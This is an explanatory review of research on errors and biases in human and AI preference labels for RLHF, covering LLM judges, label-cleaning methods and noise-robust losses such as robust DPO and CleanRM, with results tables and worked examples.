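People may judge better if a model points out possible errors. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To get training examples with known errors, OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had just found it. OpenAI then used RLHF to train the critic to write useful criticism of such code.

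On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated flawless, though most of that data was unrelated to code. It sometimes invented bugs, but contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The experiment measured the quality of the reviews and did not test a model trained on the improved labels.

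What an AI assistant shows people also affects how much they rely on it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), gave people an assistant for checking facts in a model's answers. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For labelling, this suggests that an assistant should find the relevant passage and leave the verdict to the annotator, whose judgement may otherwise just repeat the AI's.

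A simpler approach is to ask annotators to explain their choices. Wang and colleagues collected written reasons for every preference in HelpSteer2-Preference. Models trained to write reasons before naming a winner scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for models trained only to name the winner. Asking for reasons may still have made annotators more careful or helped reviewers spot poor work, but these results don't show whether it did.

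### AI judges in place of people

*RLAIF* (2023), from Google, was the first large comparison of human and AI labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues trained models with labels from people or from PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. Human evaluators preferred the trained models' summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time with human labels and 71% with AI labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. In a harmlessness test, 76% of answers were harmless after training with human labels and 88% with AI labels. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

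These results helped make AI labels common, and AI judges have improved greatly since. But the evaluators used much the same criteria as the annotators, so a bias that people and PaLM 2 shared would have raised both win rates.

A developer can also divide the labelling between humans and an AI. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which introduced MultiPref, Miranda, Wang and colleagues start with pairs that have both a human and an AI label. They train reward models on many mixtures of the two and record how well each model performs. They then train a second model to predict that performance from features of the pairs that went to humans, such as the prompt's subject and complexity and how similar the answers are. For new data, the method considers many possible divisions and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

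The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns, possibly because AI judges already do well on easy prompts and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

The method learns from reward models' scores on a benchmark, so its choices can be only as good as that benchmark. If the benchmark's correct answers favour confident wording, the method will send pairs to whichever source also favours it. Jain and colleagues used a simpler rule, relying on the AI's rating when it was confident and on people otherwise. This was more accurate than either alone, but under this rule people would never review the AI's confident mistakes.

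### Do judges copy human biases?

LLM judges learn partly from human preferences, but recent evidence suggests that they exaggerate some human biases and add others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied the appeal of length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with being chosen in human preference data (−0.12) but a positive one in the choices of a strong reward model (0.36), so human labels can't fully explain the model's preference for them.

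The order of the answers also affects AI judges far more than people. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, and some of that gap may reflect real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier estimates that put position bias in GPT-4 and Claude at between 25% and 75%. Jha still found this bias in the open models tested in 2026.

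Position bias is easy to correct, because a developer can run the judge in both orders and discard verdicts that change. This check does not detect a bias towards jargon or flattery, since the judge will pick the same answer both times. Asking the same judge again also adds little, because its errors are not independent. Using several different judges helps more, but only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar preference data may make the same ones.

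## Trials of training methods that remove or tolerate bad labels

A developer with a large set of unverified labels may not be able to afford new ones. The developer can instead repair the labels before training, or train in a way that limits the damage from wrong ones. Both approaches require assumptions about where the errors are, because nobody has marked them.

### Reward models that vote on their own training labels

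Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, a group mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. All ten learned from the same labels, but in a different order. For each pair, the researchers then averaged how strongly the models supported the annotator's choice:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(x,y_w) - r_m(x,y_l)\big)$$

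For about 25% of the training pairs this value was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher. This can happen because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many pairs, and a label that contradicts them has little influence. In one pair, with a value of −5.86, the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to detailed advice on studying for a test.

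To check the method, the Fudan group had GPT-4 judge pairs from the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest values, 54.4% of those with values near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the tenths of the training data with the lowest values did worse than chance, but models trained on the same data with the labels flipped did about as well as those trained on normal data.

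They tried two main remedies, either flipping the labels with the lowest values or replacing every label with the probability σ(μ̂), so that a label with a value of −2 becomes a 12% chance that the annotator's choice is better. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, a later paper by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), compares the resulting policies with one from ordinary RLHF. All the policies started from Llama-2-7B, and GPT-4-turbo judged responses to 100 prompts per test. The labels contained only natural errors.

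| Test | Flipped labels: won / tied / lost | Softened labels: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 66 / 24 / 10 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Ordinary requests for help | 20 / 60 / 20 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Summaries of familiar kinds of text | 53 / 5 / 42 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| Summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text | 53 / 12 / 35 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

Flipping labels helped a lot on harmful prompts but didn't help on ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels for harmful prompts contain more noise. Some annotators may have picked the less harmful answer by mistake, since Anthropic had asked them to pick the more harmful one. The gains may be larger than most developers would see, because the researchers trained without a KL penalty, which would have limited how much the policy could exploit a flawed reward model.

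### How a vote can erase the right answer

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer an agreeable but false answer to a correction. All ten reward models learn this preference from the same labels and score the false answer about 1.39 points higher. The labels that look suspicious are the 20% that favour the correction. If the developer flips or deletes them, every remaining label favours the false answer.

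Softening the labels is less harmful but still doesn't help. The new label gives the false answer an 80% chance of being better, whichever answer the annotator chose. Checking the result with GPT-4 would reveal the problem only if GPT-4 didn't share the preference for the false answer.

### Keeping only pairs with a large gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train a first reward model on all the labels and rank the pairs by the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses. They then train a second reward model on the pairs with the largest differences.

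They tested this on HH-RLHF without adding errors. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those the annotators had preferred.

| Policy | Win rate with all pairs | Best win rate with random pairs | Best win rate with large-gap pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of data) |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% of data) |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% of data) |

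With DPO, Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 66.8% to 73.6%. These are the best results from several shares of the data, so they are somewhat optimistic. Mistral also improved by more than four points with a random sample, so differences of that size may be chance.

The theoretical argument for the method is weaker than its experimental results. Lin and colleagues measure the difference between the loss from a single label and the loss that many people's labels would give. For one pair, the squared difference is (1 − *p*)²*d*², where *p* is the chance that people prefer the winner and *d* is the score gap. They average the two factors separately and conclude that pairs with *p* near 1 are best. But *p* and *d* rise together, and a pair with no score gap adds no error on this measure.

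Because the method ignores the direction of the gap, it would keep the label that preferred "That's a tough one", whose gap is among the largest. It removes ambiguous pairs rather than clearly wrong labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler's filter had the same limitation and didn't help against randomly flipped labels. Lin and colleagues also tested their reward models for sycophancy and other biases. Results varied with the share of data kept, and Lin and colleagues conclude that filtering left these biases roughly unchanged.

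### Thirteen cleaning methods on the same data

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four published datasets, again without adding errors. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the trained models' answers with a separate reward model. The table gives the average scores for some of the methods.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
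|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Outside reward models vote, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Outside reward models vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Models trained on the same labels, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Models trained on the same labels, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o judges the pair, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
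| Keep 6,000 varied prompts, ignore labels | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

The best method used six publicly available reward models that hadn't been trained on the dataset, and deleted a pair if more than half of them preferred the rejected answer. The Fudan group's label flipping did worse than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, even though Yeh and Li tried flipping four different shares of the labels and reported the best result.

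Deleting suspect pairs scored higher than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons across the five methods tested both ways. This makes sense if many of the suspect labels are correct or ambiguous. Deleting a correct label loses some information, but flipping it creates a new error, so flipping helps only when the developer can be fairly sure the label is wrong.

There are reasons to be cautious about the voting method's win. The method comes from earlier work by Yeh, so the comparison isn't fully independent. The scoring was done by a reward model, which may favour similar responses to the six reward models that voted. When GPT-4o judged win-tie rates against the uncleaned version, the method came first on only one dataset, HelpSteer2.

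Some of the benefit of cleaning may not come from removing wrong labels. Keeping 6,000 varied prompts, chosen without checking the labels, beat no cleaning on three datasets. A result on PKU-SafeRLHF is also hard to explain by label quality. Deleting only the pairs that all six reward models rejected lowered the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but deleting those pairs and others that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48.

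### Losses that expect a fixed share of errors

Instead of changing the data, a developer can change the loss. The simplest version, label smoothing, treats each label as only probably right. Let *m* be the margin by which the policy currently favours the labelled winner in DPO, and let *e* be the share of labels that are flipped. The ordinary loss is ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*), and the smoothed loss is

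$$(1-e)\,\ell(m) + e\,\ell(-m)$$

Robust DPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues, changes the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m) - e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e}$$

In a hypothetical example, 20% of labels are flipped at random, and the policy already favours the truly better answer in one pair by two points.

| Loss | If the label is right | If the label is flipped | Average |
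|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.53 |
| Label smoothing | 0.53 | 1.73 | 0.77 |
| Robust DPO | −0.54 | 2.79 | 0.13 |

The average robust DPO loss equals the loss that a correct label would give. Over many labels, the effects of the flips cancel out, and training moves the model toward the true preference.

Label smoothing does not correct for flipped labels. If people prefer an answer 80% of the time and flipped labels reduce this to 68%, smoothing reduces it further, to 61%. Smoothing can still help because the policy gains nothing by fitting any single label with more than 80% confidence, which limits how much a wrong label can change the policy.

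Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin grows. At a 20% flip rate, the loss falls by about a third of a point for every point added to the margin. A model large enough to memorise individual labels could therefore keep increasing its margins, including on flipped pairs.

The developer must also know the flip rate. If the true rate is 20% but the developer assumes 30%, the correction turns the observed 68% into 95% instead of 80%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation. They randomly flipped some labels in a task of writing positive film reviews and in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and robust DPO outperformed both ordinary DPO and label smoothing.

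Correcting for flipped labels makes an error worse when annotators share it. If 80% of them choose the agreeable false answer over the accurate one and the developer assumes a 20% flip rate, the formula counts the other 20% as flipped labels and gives an estimate that everyone prefers the false answer.

### Losses that let the error rate vary

Real annotators don't make mistakes equally often on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip probability *e*<sub>x</sub> for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, calculates it from the answers' lengths, how predictable the policy finds their wording, and the scores the policy implicitly gives them. If *p* is the policy's probability for the labelled winner, the loss is

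$$-\log\big[(1-e_x)\,p + e_x(1-p)\big]$$

The program first trains the flip estimator for a while, then alternates between improving the estimator and improving the policy.

Suppose the policy gives the labelled winner a 12% chance. Ordinary DPO would pull the policy towards that answer with a strength of 0.88. With a flip probability of 20%, the strength falls to 0.23, and at 50% the pair has no effect. At 80%, the pull is 0.09 in the other direction, so the method in effect starts to reverse the label.

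Xu and colleagues compared it with five other methods. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with injected errors. Accuracy is how often the policy ranks unseen pairs correctly. Win rates are against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, 20% flipped | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 73.9% | 65.0% | 62.9% | 56.1% |
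| Label smoothing | 75.2% | 65.7% | 64.5% | 56.1% |
| Robust DPO | 74.0% | 64.0% | 59.8% | 55.9% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 78.8% | 78.9% | 65.1% | 68.5% |

Doubling the errors left accuracy unchanged, which is suspicious. Xu and colleagues chose which labels to flip using a formula of the same type as their estimator, and flipped every pair above a threshold, so the errors followed a regular pattern that the method could learn. The researchers made the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but it still had much more information about where the errors were than a developer would have with real annotators.

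The gains were smaller without injected errors. For Pythia-1B, a small open model, accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 68.2% with ordinary DPO to 73.1%, but the win rate stayed at about 67%. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, the win rate was 88.7%, against 87.0% for ordinary DPO. UltraFeedback's labels also came from GPT-4, so that test provides little evidence about human mistakes.

The method can't represent a simple preference for long answers. Its features include how much the lengths differ but not which answer is longer, so it assumes that annotators are as likely to reject a good long answer as a good short one. Adding that information wouldn't be enough, because the labels alone can't show whether long answers are better or annotators are biased towards them.

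### Correcting many labels with a few trusted ones

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to correct a large unreliable one. Their labels are verdicts on single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of comparisons. This lets them estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. They then replace the label *r*, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

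$$\hat{r} = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If μ is 10% and ν is 30%, a thumbs-up becomes 1.17 and a thumbs-down becomes −0.5. These values average 1 over good answers and 0 over bad ones.

A small neural network first estimates the error rates for each answer, and the program corrects the labels accordingly. The program then matches the corrected answers with trusted ones using optimal transport, which finds the way to match two collections with the smallest total difference. Here the difference covers both content and label. The network adjusts its estimates to reduce this total, so if an answer has a thumbs-up but similar trusted answers are mostly bad, it raises its estimate of the chance that the thumbs-up is wrong. Finally, the reward model trains with a corrected loss much like that of robust DPO, but with two error rates for each answer.

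Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the original training labels as the trusted set and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied by answer. They compared CleanRM with 20 other methods for handling noisy labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
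|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One estimated error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method, TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Other methods therefore achieve most of the gain over no correction, and CleanRM adds between 0.013 and 0.052. CleanRM had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but several competitors had a lower average absolute error. The main comparison also lacks a reward model trained on the trusted labels alone, which would show how much the noisy labels contribute.

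The better reward models produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B against reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and measured its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The score was 0.665 with no correction, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. For Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.522, 0.667 and 0.696.

In a dataset of 100,000 labels, a 5% trusted set is 5,000 labels. On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the trusted set, which would be 3,000 labels in this example. Trusted labels mattered more when there were more errors. If a trusted label costs 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the full 5% would double the labelling budget.

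### What it takes to correct a shared error

CleanRM could correct some mistakes that most annotators make, but its formula works only if they approve true answers more often than false ones. Suppose they approve 80% of confident false answers and 90% of true ones. The error rates are 80% and 10%. These add up to 90%, and the formula needs a total below 100%, so it still works. But a thumbs-up then counts as 2 and a thumbs-down as −8, so small mistakes in the estimated rates have large effects.

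Pan and colleagues didn't test this, because they treated the datasets' original labels as clean. Any bias the original annotators shared is therefore in both the trusted set and the test set. To remove it, a developer would need trusted labels from people with the time and knowledge to check the facts, or from tasks with known answers.

The trusted set must also include the kind of answer that misleads annotators. If such answers make up 1% of the data, a random sample of 5,000 contains only about 50. The developer could look for more, but CleanRM matches the two collections as wholes. A trusted set with too many misleading answers could therefore distort its estimates for other answers.

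Outside reward models are cheaper. If most of them score the correction above the false but agreeable answer, a vote would delete the 80% of labels that favour the agreeable answer and keep the 20% that favour the correction. They are less useful when they share the annotators' bias, and the models that Fein and colleagues tested may share a bias towards confident answers. An LLM judge has the same limitation unless it can look up the facts. Before relying on either method, a developer could test it on a few hundred fact-checked pairs to see whether it mostly deletes wrong labels or correct ones.
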